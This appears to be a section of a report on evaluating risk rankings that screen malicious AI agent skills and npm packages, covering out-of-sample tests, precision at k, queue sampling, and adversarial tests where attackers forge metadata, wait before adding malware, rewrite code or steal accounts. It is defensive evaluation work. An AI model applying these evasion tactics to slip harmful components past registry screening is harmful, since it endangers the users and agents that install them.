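Stronger signals can lead to automatic action. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks that can automatically warn publishers who reach the threshold for a possible ban. The registry may act against the account if a later check gives the same result. Weaker signals don't trigger automatic penalties. A severe content finding can also affect trust in a publisher's other work by putting the publisher on hold, which hides their future releases until someone reviews the case. The registry can lift the hold if the finding turns out to be false.

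### Testing on later data and new publishers

A fair test of a ranking uses components released after its designers chose the weights, and scores each one using only the information available on the day of its release. SourceRank seemed accurate on old data because its scores already included penalties for packages the registry had removed.

The test should also include publishers that are new to the ranking. *SkillSieve* tried a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.918 in an ordinary test. The score fell to 0.671 when none of the authors in the test appeared in the training data. The higher score probably depended partly on recognizing particular authors' habits.

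New sources of harmless skills can cause an even larger drop. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score SKILL.md files, using 9,740 labelled skills from 11 sources. The table shows how many harmless skills this model and ModernBERT, another trained model, would flag to catch 99% of the malicious ones.

| Test skills | SkillScreen | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
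| From the same sources as the training skills | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| With new families of attacks | 22.6% | 30.4% |
| From new sources | 50.5% | 74.7% |

The researchers also fixed the thresholds before the test, as a registry would have to. Thresholds that flagged 8–11% of harmless skills from familiar sources flagged 56–64% of those from new ones. Some of the new skills were unusual. In one set, the harmless and malicious versions differed only in a command, and SkillScreen flagged them all. These models used only the skills' content, but a ranking that uses facts about origin could fail the same way when a registry attracts a new group of publishers.

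### Measuring the top and bottom of the queue

The most useful measure for a reviewer is precision at *k*, the share of harmful components among the first *k* findings, where *k* is the number the reviewer has time to read. In the invented example, where *k* is 120, a random order has a precision of 2.6%, and putting new publishers first raises it to 9.8%. A perfect ranking would place all 27 harmful components in the first 120, for a precision of 22.5%.

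Measures that cover the whole ranking, such as AUROC, can hide important differences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious skill ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. On new sources, SkillScreen had an AUROC of 0.916 and GPT-5.5 had 0.914. But to catch 95.6% of the malicious skills, GPT-5.5 would have flagged 78.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 24–33% for SkillScreen. Huang and colleagues also found that the language models they prompted gave only 13 to 60 different probabilities, so many skills were tied and a reviewer's queue would need another rule to order them.

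A test should also count the harmful components that trust signals moved down the ranking. The simplest way is to rank the same findings twice, first by content alone and then with the facts about origin added, and count the harmful components that are in the top 120 of the first ranking but not the second. An overall improvement can hide these losses, particularly if the components all come from stolen accounts.

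Reviewers also need to sample the bottom of the queue, because they only learn whether a finding is harmful by reading it. If they never read findings from established publishers, their records will contain no malware from that group, and a ranking trained on those records will give the group even lower risk scores. The sample has to be fairly large. Pandey and colleagues read 140 benign skills and found no threats, which means with 95% confidence that at most about 2.1% of the group are threats. In the invented example, a sample of 140 findings from established publishers would have about a one-in-seven chance of missing all 11 harmful components.

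### Testing against attackers who adapt

Testing a ranking on past attacks shows how it would have performed against attackers who weren't trying to beat it. To see how it performs against attackers who are, a tester can take known harmful components, change whatever an attacker could change, and rank them again.

| What the attacker can do | What to change in the test |
|---|---|
| Edit the component's details | Description, repository link and number of versions |
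| Spend a little money | Stars and downloads |
| Wait | Account age and a series of harmless releases |
| Steal an account | Every fact about the publisher |

The tester then counts how many harmful components remain in the first 120 after each change. These counts show how much effort it takes to beat the ranking, which is more informative than a single accuracy figure.

Li and colleagues designed their lookalike-package detector to withstand an attacker who can forge descriptions, links and version numbers. They assume that the attacker can't fake a package's creation date or long release history, or copy its code and add malware without leaving traces. They report that the detector still works well when the details are forged, because it also compares the packages' contents. But the assumption about dates fails when attackers publish a package and wait before adding malware. *ConfuGuard*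 examined 240 malicious npm packages with misleading names and found that 32 (13.3%) had added the malware at least five days after the first release.

A test of the ranking also needs to alter the content. *One Detector Fits All* rewrites the code of malicious packages so that it looks different but behaves the same, then checks whether detectors still recognise it. A full test would change the code and the facts about its origin together, since a real attacker can change both.

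Stolen accounts are the hardest case for a risk ranking that rates familiar publishers as safer. Such a ranking would have moved down all 21 malicious npm releases that Santos-Grueiro traced to stolen accounts, and only the releases' content or a change in how they were published could have moved them back up.
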